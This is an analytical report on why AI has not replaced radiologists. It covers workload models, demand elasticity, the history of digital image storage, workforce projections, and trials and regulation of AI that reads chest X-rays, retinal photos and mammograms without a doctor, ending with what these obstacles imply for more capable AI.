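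Most radiologists who read scans at home probably do so only part of the time. RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology* describes a survey of 424 breast radiologists, a third of whom read scans at home for about a quarter of their clinical time. Only 5 percent were completely remote, according to *Breast Remote Reading*. But breast radiologists also have to be in the clinic to do biopsies. At New York University, more than 60 radiologists are fully remote and about 215 work on site or split their time, according to RSNA.

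Radiologists who work on site probably spend between a third and two-thirds of the day reading scans. A reasonable guess for those who read from home all day is 90 percent, though none of these studies timed them.

### What faster reading does to output

Suppose reading takes up a share r of a radiologist's work, and AI removes a fraction f of the reading time. The work per scan falls from 1 to 1 − rf, so each radiologist can handle more scans by a factor of

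1 / (1 − rf)

| Reading time AI removes (f) | r = 0.36 | r = 0.52 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 1.56 | 2.08 | 10 |

The top row uses the time saving that Huang and colleagues measured for AI-drafted X-ray reports. If a radiologist spends 36 percent of the day reading scans, that saving adds 6 percent to output, and AI that did all the reading would add only 56 percent. If the radiologist spends 90 percent of the day reading, AI that did all of it would let them handle ten times as many scans.

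If the number of scans stayed the same, the need for radiologists would fall by rf. With r at 0.36 and AI doing all the reading, the need would fall by 36 percent, equivalent to nearly 14,000 of the radiologists practising in the United States in 2022. Other tasks therefore limit how many jobs AI could remove by reading scans, but the limit is high.

The formula also assumes that the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Setting protocols and discussing results do, but teaching and meetings mostly don't. If none of the other work grew, a radiologist who took half as long to read each scan could read twice as many, whatever the value of r. The 36 percent figure would then mean much less protection for radiologists than the table suggests.

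Hospitals can also cut the other work or give it to someone else. Radiologists have coped with the current shortage partly by spending less time on teaching, research and leadership, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase*. An Australian practice hired an assistant who took over about 679 hours of phone calls and paperwork in a year (AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours*). That was at most about 11 hours for each of the practice's more than 60 radiologists, but it could hire more assistants. AI could also take over some of these tasks. Langlotz's *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites research in which software could set the protocol for 69 percent of scans with 95 percent accuracy.

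The value of r also varies between radiologists, so an average doesn't show who would lose work. If AI took over all reading, hospitals would still need radiologists on site for procedures and consultations, but those who read scans from home would have almost nothing left to do.

### How much demand would have to grow

Cheaper reading could lead doctors to order more scans. Demand elasticity measures how strongly they would respond, as the percentage change in the quantity demanded for a one percent change in price. The number of radiologists employed stays the same only if the number of scans rises by the same factor as output per radiologist, 1 / (1 − rf).

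Suppose first that the radiologist's work is the entire cost of a scan, and that the price falls in step with it, to 1 − rf of its old level. With an elasticity of ε, ignoring the minus sign, the number of scans rises by a factor of (1 − rf)^(−ε). The number of radiologists needed changes by

(1 − rf)^(1 − ε)

At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same. Below 1 it falls, and above 1 it rises. The last case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

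But a scan also requires a scanner, a technologist and a building. If the radiologist's fee is a share s of the full price, the price falls only to 1 − s·rf, and the elasticity that keeps employment constant is

ε = ln(1 − rf) / ln(1 − s·rf)

For small savings this is roughly 1/s. If a scan costs $200 and $40 of that is the radiologist's fee, s is 0.2. If r is 0.36 and AI halves reading time, the radiologist's work per scan falls by 18 percent, which cuts the price by $7.20, or 3.6 percent. Doctors would then have to order 22 percent more scans, which requires an elasticity of about 5.4. If AI did all the reading, the required elasticity would be about 6.

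Demand for medical care is far less sensitive to price than an elasticity of 5.4 implies. At that elasticity, a 10 percent price increase would cut the number of scans by about 40 percent. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, estimate that moving someone from traditional insurance to a plan with high out-of-pocket costs cuts their spending by only around 15 percent, even though it raises the price they face by far more than 10 percent. Faster reading may not even lower the price of a scan, since Medicare pays the same fee however long the radiologist takes.

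Any large rebound would therefore have to come from faster reports. An emergency doctor who can get a CT report within the hour may order a scan that would be pointless if the report took two days. Mousa's main example of a rebound is of this kind.

### What digital storage did

Until around 2000, most hospitals printed scans on film and carried them around in paper jackets. They switched to picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store images digitally and show them on any screen in the hospital. Mousa reports that within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital had become 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT. She also reports that the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for those admitted.

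According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered more scans per visit and found new uses for them. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common.

Results elsewhere were less dramatic. At St George's Hospital in London, reporting times fell by 27 to 36 percent and each radiologist reported 18 percent more examinations (Health Imaging, *PACS powers productivity improvements*). The hospital did 30 percent more examinations a month in 2006 than in 2002, with 15 percent more radiologists (AuntMinnie, *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*). Researchers who studied two American hospitals found a large gain at Massachusetts General and none at New York University (Health Imaging, *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement*).

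It is much less clear that digital storage caused the 60 percent rise. Scanners also became faster in the same years, as Mousa acknowledges, and American doctors earned more when they did more scans. Separating these causes requires a comparison with hospitals that did not switch. A British study, *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, compared an NHS hospital trust that installed PACS with three that did not. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose from 8.1 to 10.2 percent at the trust with PACS but rose by more at the other three. Outpatients at the trust with PACS also had fewer repeat X-rays relative to the others, perhaps because doctors could find the earlier ones.

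In the one controlled comparison, digital storage coincided with slower growth in scanning. The comparison covered only a few years and a single adopting trust, and British hospitals did not earn a fee for each extra scan, so it can't rule out a rebound in America. But scanning also kept growing long after the switch to digital storage. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, used a Dutch hospital's digital archive to count scans on nights, weekends and holidays from 2006 to 2020. The workload quadrupled, almost entirely because of CT, even though the hospital already stored its images digitally in 2006. Digital storage probably caused some of the American rise, but there is little reason to think it caused most of it.

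AI also has less waiting time to remove than PACS did. For office and outpatient scans covered by Medicare, the average time to interpretation between 2014 and 2023 was 0.109 days, according to HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026). Radiologists evidently read most of these scans the day they were taken, and AI can't make a same-day report arrive two days sooner. The average more than doubled over the decade, however, so some patients do wait.

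### Are Americans having more scans or fewer?

Some economists doubt that demand for scans has grown much. In an April 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, Cutler and Klarnet wrote that imaging use had stabilised or fallen between 2010 and 2016. They argued that this had helped the country avoid a shortage, since it could meet the need for imaging without more radiologists.

The trade publication Radiology Business objected at once in *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*, which cited three studies against the article. They found that emergency departments had greatly increased their use of CT since 2013, that radiologists' caseloads had grown 31 percent since 2018, and that spending on radiology had risen almost 36 percent between 2010 and 2021. The spending figure is the weakest evidence, because consumer prices rose by about 24 percent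 in the same period and the population also grew.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides counted different things. Cutler and Klarnet's longer paper measures images per 1,000 Medicare patients, a rate that rose by about 80 images a year in the early 2000s. Growth slowed for every type of scan between 2006 and 2008, and since then some types have fallen and others have risen slowly. But a country with a growing and aging population can need more scans even if the rate per person is flat. Radiologists' workload can also grow faster than the number of scans, as it did at the Dutch hospital, where on-call CT scans increased and X-rays declined.

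Cutler and Klarnet are probably right that growth in imaging per person slowed, but wrong about radiologists, whose number grew while hospitals struggled to fill posts. The time patients waited for an interpretation also rose by 113 percent between 2014 and 2023, as one would expect if scans were increasing faster than radiologists could read them.

The slowdown also counts against the idea that cheaper scans lead to many more scans. Medicare's prices for imaging have fallen since 2000, and somewhat faster since 2010, yet growth in scans slowed. Cutler and Klarnet suggest that doctors may have ordered fewer scans because each one paid less. Growth may also have slowed because insurers began requiring approval in advance, more patients had to pay part of the cost, and doctors became more aware of the harm from unnecessary scans. They also suggest that digital storage reduced repeat scans,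 the opposite of the effect Mousa describes. But they found no slowdown in other countries, which also moved to digital images, so causes specific to American insurance and payment look more likely.

The number of scans also overstates the demand for radiologists. Radiologists interpreted 72.1 percent of imaging studies for patients in traditional Medicare in 2022, and other doctors, especially cardiologists, interpreted the rest (AuntMinnie's *HPI: Almost a third of image interpretation done by nonradiologists*).

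### Projections to 2055

The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, founded by the American College of Radiology, has projected both the supply of radiologists and the use of imaging. According to Radiology Business, the institute counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled in Medicare in 2023. It expects that number to rise 26 percent to 47,119 by 2055 if the number of training places stays the same, or 40 percent to 52,591 if it keeps growing.

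The researchers first projected imaging to 2055 by holding use per person at its recent level for each age group and letting only the population change. Scans then grow by 17 to 27 percent, depending on the type, mostly because there will be more people and partly because they will be older. If recent trends in use continue until 2030 and then stop, CT grows by 45 percent and nuclear medicine shrinks by 6 percent. If the trends last until 2035, CT grows by 59 percent and nuclear medicine shrinks by 21 percent. The size of this difference is a reason to distrust any single number for 2055.

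The institute expects today's shortage to persist because supply and demand grow at similar rates in its main projection. Its lead researcher, Eric Christensen, stressed that the studies estimate whether the shortage is getting better or worse, not when it will end, according to AuntMinnie's *HPI*.

The projections leave out AI, which could easily change the result. Suppose scans grow by 25 percent and AI halves reading time. Even with r at only 0.36, the work would grow by 2.5 percent (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025), while the number of radiologists would grow by 26 percent. The shortage could become a surplus even if AI read no scans on its own.

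Langlotz tried to include AI in a forecast over a shorter period. He listed radiologists' tasks, estimated how much time 15 kinds of AI would save on each, and projected that radiologists' hours would fall by 33 percent in five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Many of the estimates are his own judgment, because no one had measured the effect. The result barely depends on how much of the job is reading scans. When he raised the share of the job spent performing and interpreting scans from 67 to 80 percent, the projected fall was 35 percent.

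Langlotz nonetheless considers job losses unlikely, because he expects growth in scans to more than offset the time saved. His central estimate does not support that, because offsetting a 33 percent fall in radiologists' hours would require scans to grow by 49 percent in five years (1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.49), or more than 8 percent a year. The growth he cites, a near doubling of CT, MRI and similar scans over the past decade, is about 7 percent a year and excludes X-rays, which have grown more slowly. Caseloads have grown by 31 percent since 2018, or roughly 4 percent a year. At that rate, radiologists' hours would fall by almost a fifth over the five years.

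Langlotz's conclusion is better supported by the low end of his range, where growth of only about 3 percent a year would offset a 14 percent saving. The low end may also be more realistic, because the central estimate assumes that AI will read half of all mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays without a radiologist, which American rules don't currently allow, and Langlotz doubts that every hospital will adopt every tool.

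### How much of the failed forecast this explains

Growth in scans helps explain why the profession expanded, but not why AI failed to displace it. Suppose AI had cut the reading time for every scan by 10 percent between 2018 and 2026. This is a generous assumption, since few British departments reported any reduction in workload. With r at 0.52, the work per scan would have fallen by about 5 percent. If the number of scans had stayed the same, hospitals would have needed about 5 percent fewer radiologists, and retirements could easily have accounted for that reduction.

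Even with no growth in demand for scans, Hinton's forecast would have failed by a wide margin, because AI had taken over so little of the reading. Radiologists' other tasks mattered even less than demand. They would limit job losses if AI did most of the reading, but AI that saves a few percent of reading time still leaves radiologists with nearly all of it.

The growth in scans since 2016 is not a good example of the Jevons paradox. That would require AI to have made scans cheaper or faster, and doctors to have ordered more of them as a result. But reports became slower over most of this period, and a growing, ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. Mousa writes that "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become". This is true of the past decade, but the machines did not cause much of the extra work.

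A rebound could still come if AI starts to take over whole readings, and it would probably differ by type of scan. Emergency doctors could order more CTs if results came faster, since more patients might benefit from one. The number of screening mammograms depends mainly on how many women are of screening age and how often guidelines recommend screening, so faster reading would add few. If AI read half of those mammograms without a radiologist, breast radiologists would have little new reading to replace them.

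## Where AI reads scans without a radiologist

Regulators allow a few AI products to report results that no doctor has checked. These products help test explanations of why the forecast failed, because each got past at least one obstacle that stops AI elsewhere. If hospitals still rarely used a product after regulators approved it, something other than a lack of approval must have held them back.

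### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people who have it need regular eye checks. The IDx-DR software lets a family doctor's clinic do these checks without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and if the software finds more than mild disease, the patient should see a specialist; otherwise, the patient should come back in a year. If the photographs are too poor to read, the software gives no result and the patient needs a specialist's exam.

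The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The software caught about 87 percent of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and cleared about 90 percent of the others. Many people with diabetes get no eye exam at all, so even software that misses some cases could find disease that would otherwise go undetected.

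IDx-DR has since overcome most of the obstacles that radiology AI still faces. Medicare pays for the exam, and the maker covers clinics' losses from the software's mistakes. Eye specialists may have had little reason to resist it because, as Fooken and colleagues point out, they lose little income if the software mainly screens people who would otherwise go without an exam.

Yet one large database of American insurance claims recorded only about 15,000 autonomous retinal exams between 2018 and mid-2023. Nearly 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, so even if the database missed most of the exams, few of them had one. The remaining obstacles are probably practical. A clinic has to buy the camera, train someone to use it, and find time for the exam during a visit about something else.

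### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its CE mark in 2022. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and it leaves all other chest X-rays to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains this restriction partly by the subjectivity of radiologists' own judgments.

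Before a hospital switches ChestLink on, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to find out how many it could report. The company says ChestLink may automate 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting. In 2022, Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* forecast that fully autonomous use would begin in early 2023.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands had been working with Oxipit since 2018. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes a test there on about 20,000 chest X-rays, in which ChestLink could report 15 to 20 percent of them with a sensitivity of 99.9 percent. But more than three years after the CE mark, the hospital still had a doctor validate every result. Oxipit (2025) says that in Norway's first pilot, at the Vestre Viken hospital trust, ChestLink would write preliminary reports for radiologists to review, and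 that use without review was a future goal. Neither site had reached autonomous reading, though other customers may have.

Leiden cited the law as its reason. According to Oxipit, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act both require a doctor to validate a diagnosis before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. The AI Act is a doubtful reason because, The Next Web reports, its oversight duty will apply to medical devices only from August 2028. National rules are a stronger reason. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in Britain because a human has to sign the report.

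Leiden also had little to gain. It takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and a doctor spends 3 to 4 minutes on each. If ChestLink reported 15 to 20 percent of them on its own, it would save between 170 and 310 hours a year, or at most about 15 percent of one full-time radiologist's working time. To get that saving, the hospital would have to settle new questions about law, insurance and patient safety.

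### How many chest X-rays AI can clear

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) independently tested a commercial program of this kind on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Chest radiologists who did not know the program's answers decided which X-rays were really normal.

The program recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1 percent, compared with 72.3 percent in the hospitals' original reports. Part of that gap probably arose because radiologists leave harmless findings out of their reports. The gap was smaller for critical findings, at 99.8 percent versus 93.5 percent.

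The program missed so little because it flagged almost every X-ray, calling only 130 normal. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that 120 of these were normal, nine showed something minor, such as an extra rib, and one showed a faint pneumonia that was also missing from the hospital's own report. The program could therefore have correctly reported only 7.8 percent of a hospital's chest X-rays without a radiologist.

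Two numbers determine that share:

share removed = share of scans that are normal × share of normal scans the AI clears

In the Danish hospitals, 28 percent of chest X-rays were normal and the program could identify 28 percent of those, so it could have reported about 7.8 percent of all the X-rays without a radiologist. Better software could identify more of the normal X-rays, but the share that are normal depends on the patients, and most people who have a chest X-ray in a hospital have something wrong with them. Among outpatients, who are healthier, the program could have reported 11.6 percent.

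The definition of "normal" also matters. In a later study of 1,961 patients, Plesner's group counted X-rays with only minor findings as unremarkable and tried several thresholds. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the AI could then clear between 24.5 and 52.7 percent of these while catching at least 98 percent of the rest. At the top of that range, it could report about a fifth of all X-rays. It missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists had, but its mistakes were more severe on average, probably because the radiologists knew why the patient had come. Nash and colleagues add that there is no agreed definition of normal, and that even a truly normal X-ray may need follow-up, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight.

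Both Danish studies used past X-rays. After each study, the researchers called for a trial on new patients before wider use. After the first, they also suggested that radiologists still review the AI's reports.

### Why double reading leaves work to remove

Breast screening suits this kind of AI much better. The women have no symptoms, and about 97 percent of their mammograms are normal, according to the German company Vara. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each read every mammogram, including the normal ones. If either finds something suspicious, several radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman.

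The second reading of a mammogram is meant to catch cancers the first one missed, which is possible for fewer than 1 in 100 women screened because the rest have no cancer to find. If AI takes over the second reading, a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, and radiologists can still discuss any case where the AI and the first reader disagree. In the United States, only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI that took over that reading would leave no human reader.

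If a radiologist still reads every mammogram once, AI can remove at most half of the radiologists' readings in a double-reading programme. To remove more, AI would have to read some mammograms alone.

### Screening trials in Sweden, Germany and Britain

MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, randomly assigned each to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's output while reading.

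This reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, close to the maximum possible reduction of 50 percent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which chance could just about explain. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in that analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2 percent of women with AI and 2.0 percent without.

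Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, because screening often missed those cancers. The MASAI trial found 12 percent fewer of these interval cancers with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI was no worse, which was all it was designed to show.

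PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites that used Vara's software. Two radiologists read every mammogram, with or without AI. The software tagged 57 percent of the mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal that it had rated highly suspicious.

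Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and 204 of them, or about one in 11, led to a cancer diagnosis. Older CAD software had put thousands of false marks on mammograms for each additional cancer found.

These rates depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and the rest in their usual software, which left more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the mammogram. Before the adjustment, recall was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Cancer detection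 was higher with AI both before and after the adjustment, but the unadjusted difference was smaller (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0). More than half of the adjusted gain was very early cancers still inside the milk ducts.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if no one had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls were 15 percent lower. Across the whole study, radiologists found 45 cancers, 1.6 percent of all those detected, on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Twenty of these were in the AI group, compared with 204 cancers linked to the safety net. But the study did not yet have data on interval cancers, so nobody knew how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

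Leaving the tagged mammograms unread would remove 57 percent of the readings but save only about 43 percent of the reading time, because normal mammograms are quick to read. This estimate uses the average times of radiologists working with the AI, who spent 39 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 67 seconds on the others.

The British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used past screening records of 50,000 women from two London centres. It kept the first radiologist's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's software. Pairs of readers then settled the disputed cases as they would in practice. The AI could not process about 9 percent of the cases, which would still have needed two people. Overall, the number of human readings fell by 46 percent.

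Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers, but the readers had 53 percent more disputes to settle. Warren and colleagues assumed that settling a dispute takes five times as long as an ordinary reading and estimated that total reading time would fall by 40 percent.

Discussing the disputed cases also removed much of the potential benefit. Before the pairs met, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15 percent with two human readers. After the discussion, the shares fell to 9 and 6 percent. The pairs had overruled the AI on many women who did have cancer, but in 36 of the 84 such cases with a known location, the AI had not marked the right place, so a reader who looked where it pointed would have had good reason to dismiss the warning.

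Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, cite MASAI and the British study as evidence that AI can cut reading work by almost half, but stress that a human remained accountable in both. They are too generous in calling the British study an independent trial, because it changed no patient's care and several of its researchers worked for Google. None of the three studies tested what happens to patients when no radiologist reads their scans.

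Some programmes already use AI for the second reading. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm has done so since 2023, according to the software's maker, Lunit. AuntMinnie's *Lunit collaborates with Swedish hospital on mammography AI study* gives an expected volume of 78,000 screening exams a year, so the hospital could avoid nearly 78,000 human readings a year. According to Hall, Lunit announced in September 2026 that other sites in the Stockholm region would follow. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so this is not autonomous reading as defined here, but it removes more work than ChestLink could at Leiden.

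### What Vara's software may report alone

Vara's September 2026 certification goes further, because no radiologist has to read the mammograms its software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certification covers only organised screening programmes, not women with symptoms.

As The Next Web points out, PRAIM, the main published evidence for the product, tested AI-supported double reading, not AI reading without a radiologist. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Eisemann and colleagues' simulation comes closer to what regulators certified, and it suggests that the software would wrongly clear very few of the cancers that radiologists now find. A trial in which radiologists did not read the mammograms that the software cleared would also show how many women later developed cancer.

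Vara's software is already widely used to assist radiologists. The company says that more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on it, though its documents give different figures. But Germany's binding screening guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch to autonomous use immediately. It argues that guideline writers had nothing to assess until a certified product existed.

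### How monitoring returns a site to radiologists

Vara attributes the certification mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. For each screening site, ATMON sets the score below which a mammogram counts as clearly normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray machines, faults in the system, daily performance signals, and the site's rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, the software stops reporting alone at that site and radiologists resume reading every mammogram.

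A live British test showed why each site needs its own recall threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's software at 12 London sites without showing doctors the results. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023 the software flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

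That software had begun flagging too many women, a problem that shows up quickly. Software that clears too many women is more dangerous and can be harder to notice. Suppose a site screens 500 women a week and its AI clears 57 percent of them. At PRAIM's error rate of 45 cancers in 262,055 cleared mammograms, the AI would wrongly clear one woman with cancer about every 20 weeks. At double that rate, it would do so about every 10 weeks. Since no radiologist reads those mammograms, the site would learn of a missed cancer only when the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

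The daily signals therefore have to be indirect. If the share of mammograms that the AI cleared rose from 57 to 65 percent, the site could notice within a week, because chance alone would rarely move a weekly figure by more than about 4 points. But if the AI cleared the usual share and missed more cancers among them, the share would not change. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that AI has cleared. In screening, they would have to read about 5,800 to expect to find one missed cancer.

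Returning a site to full human reading also requires enough radiologists. If AI had been removing 57 percent of the readings, the workload would suddenly rise to 2.3 times its previous level (1 / 0.43). A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not cope for long. Programmes would have to keep spare radiologists, share them with other sites or let women wait, and sharing would not work if a fault affected every site at once. The safety system therefore limits how many radiologists a programme can do without, at least until the software has a long record of running without interruption.

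### Which obstacle held back each case

The table compares these products and studies. "Approval" covers both permission to sell the software and permission to use it in place of a human reader. The last column gives the obstacle that seems to have limited use most, and how certain that is.

| Case | Accuracy | Workflow | Approval | Liability | Payment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
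| IDx-DR, United States | Adequate in a trial | Clinics need a camera and trained staff | Granted | Maker accepts it | Medicare pays | Workflow (uncertain) |
| ChestLink, Leiden | High, but clears only 15–20% | Built into the radiologists' worklist | May be sold, but a doctor must validate | Unsettled | No sign of a problem | Approval for use (fairly certain) |
| Normal chest X-rays, Denmark | High, but clears only about 8–20% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Doctors are salaried | Small benefit and no live trial (uncertain) |
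| Vara, Germany | Autonomous use only simulated | Assistant already in wide use | May be sold, but guideline requires two readers | Unclear | Unclear | Approval for use (fairly certain, but only months old) |
| AI as second reader, British screening | Good on past cases | Screening software could not accept AI results | Programme requires two human readers | Unclear | Mostly salaried | Approval for use, then workflow (fairly certain) |
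| AI as second reader, Stockholm | Good in a trial and in use | Solved | Granted | A radiologist still reads every scan | No sign of a problem | None (in routine use since 2023) |

Approval to sell IDx-DR and ChestLink did not remove every obstacle to their use. ChestLink was still subject to other rules about who must sign a report. No such rule blocked IDx-DR, which also had a source of payment, but most people with diabetes still did not get the exam.

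Hospitals had reasons other than fees to hold back from autonomous reading. Danish hospital doctors are salaried, so if fees were the only obstacle, Denmark's public hospitals should have been among the first to adopt it. Instead, the two chest X-ray studies ended with calls for further trials. Fees may still matter a great deal in the United States, and salaried radiologists may still fear for their jobs.

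The Copenhagen region's public breast screening programme in Denmark introduced AI into routine screening but kept a radiologist reading every mammogram. A study of the programme, cited in the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, found that AI cut reading work by 34 percent and raised cancer detection by 17 percent. So hospitals in the same region, with salaried doctors, adopted AI that removed one of two readers, while AI that would remove a scan's sole reader was used only in studies of past X-rays.

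Stockholm fits the same pattern. In both places, a qualified person was still responsible for every scan, so the programmes avoided the hardest questions about law and liability. But the savings were also much larger than with chest X-rays, and better trials supported them. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart, particularly since the makers supplied much of the information about how hospitals use their products.

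Public opinion may be another obstacle. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI. Patients in Britain may also have a legal right to refuse a decision made entirely by a machine, so hospitals would have to keep a human alternative available.

The table probably understates the importance of liability, because a hospital doesn't have to resolve it until the law lets AI report alone. Leiden was already working with lawyers and regulators on insurance for cases where the AI and a doctor disagree. If the Netherlands dropped its requirement for a doctor, the hospital would still have to finish that work before it could save its 170 to 310 hours a year.

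## Which of these obstacles would slow transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which most people take to mean AI able to do most human work. Current models fall well short of that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says today's AI is still worse than humans at almost everything. Radiology therefore can't show directly how institutions would treat transformative AI. But each obstacle in radiology depended on a condition that may or may not hold for far more capable AI, or in workplaces unlike a hospital.

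An obstacle could delay the development of transformative AI or its use once it exists. The obstacles in radiology mostly delayed use. Developers kept building better models while hospitals waited for clearances, insurance and billing codes.

### Obstacles that better AI removes

Most radiology products do a single task because developers had to train a separate program for each one. Broader models such as RADAR are already removing that need. AI able to do most human work would not need dozens of separate programs to handle a radiologist's tasks, so this obstacle would hardly slow it.

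A radiology program performs poorly at a new hospital only when it can't adapt and the hospital can't easily check its answers. A radiologist who changes jobs also meets unfamiliar scanners and patients, but learns from colleagues and from cases that turn out differently than expected. An AI that learned the same way would lose much less accuracy.

Checking an AI's work takes much more effort in some fields than in others. In mathematics, an AI can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a one in 20 chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the checker discards the failures. A radiology program that was right one time in 20 would be useless, because a doctor would have to work out which reports to keep. In Huang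 and colleagues' study, even good drafts saved radiologists only a modest part of their time.

Some researchers think that slow feedback from the real world limits AI development itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to fail on real roads to learn from their failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data today's AI needs and could shrink as AI learns more efficiently.

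This reply is convincing about learning but less convincing about proving that a system is safe. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because insurers have records of millions of similar drivers. A new kind of AI has no such record, and in breast screening even a perfect program would need a year or more to establish one.

Radiologists' other tasks protect their jobs only while AI can't do them. AI that could do most human work could presumably also set protocols, teach and discuss results with other doctors. Procedures such as biopsies would protect radiologists for longer, because they also require capable robots. Some patients may always want to hear bad news from a person, but that would not be enough work for 38,000 radiologists.

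### When people have to work with AI

Studies outside medicine have also found that giving people AI doesn't reliably make them more productive. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI raised the output of customer-support agents by 15 percent on average, and by much more among novices. In an experiment with management consultants, those who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Cho and colleagues attribute such differences to five factors, including how skilled the workers are, how quickly they learn to use AI, and whether their targets reward what AI is good at.

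All five factors concern people who share the work with AI, so they would matter much less if AI did a job from start to finish. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gains from automation depend on the order of the tasks as well as how many AI can do, partly because each handover takes time. Suppose a job has six steps and AI can do three. The work changes hands five times if those are the first, third and fifth steps, but only once if they are the first three. A small improvement in AI may therefore save a lot of time if it lets AI do a step between two it could already do.

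### Obstacles that depend on where AI works

Better AI would not by itself remove the need for a licence. Medicare requires a practitioner to sign the report, with no exception for software that is more accurate than the practitioner. Greater accuracy would make it easier to argue for changing the law, but legislators and regulators would still have to agree to change it.

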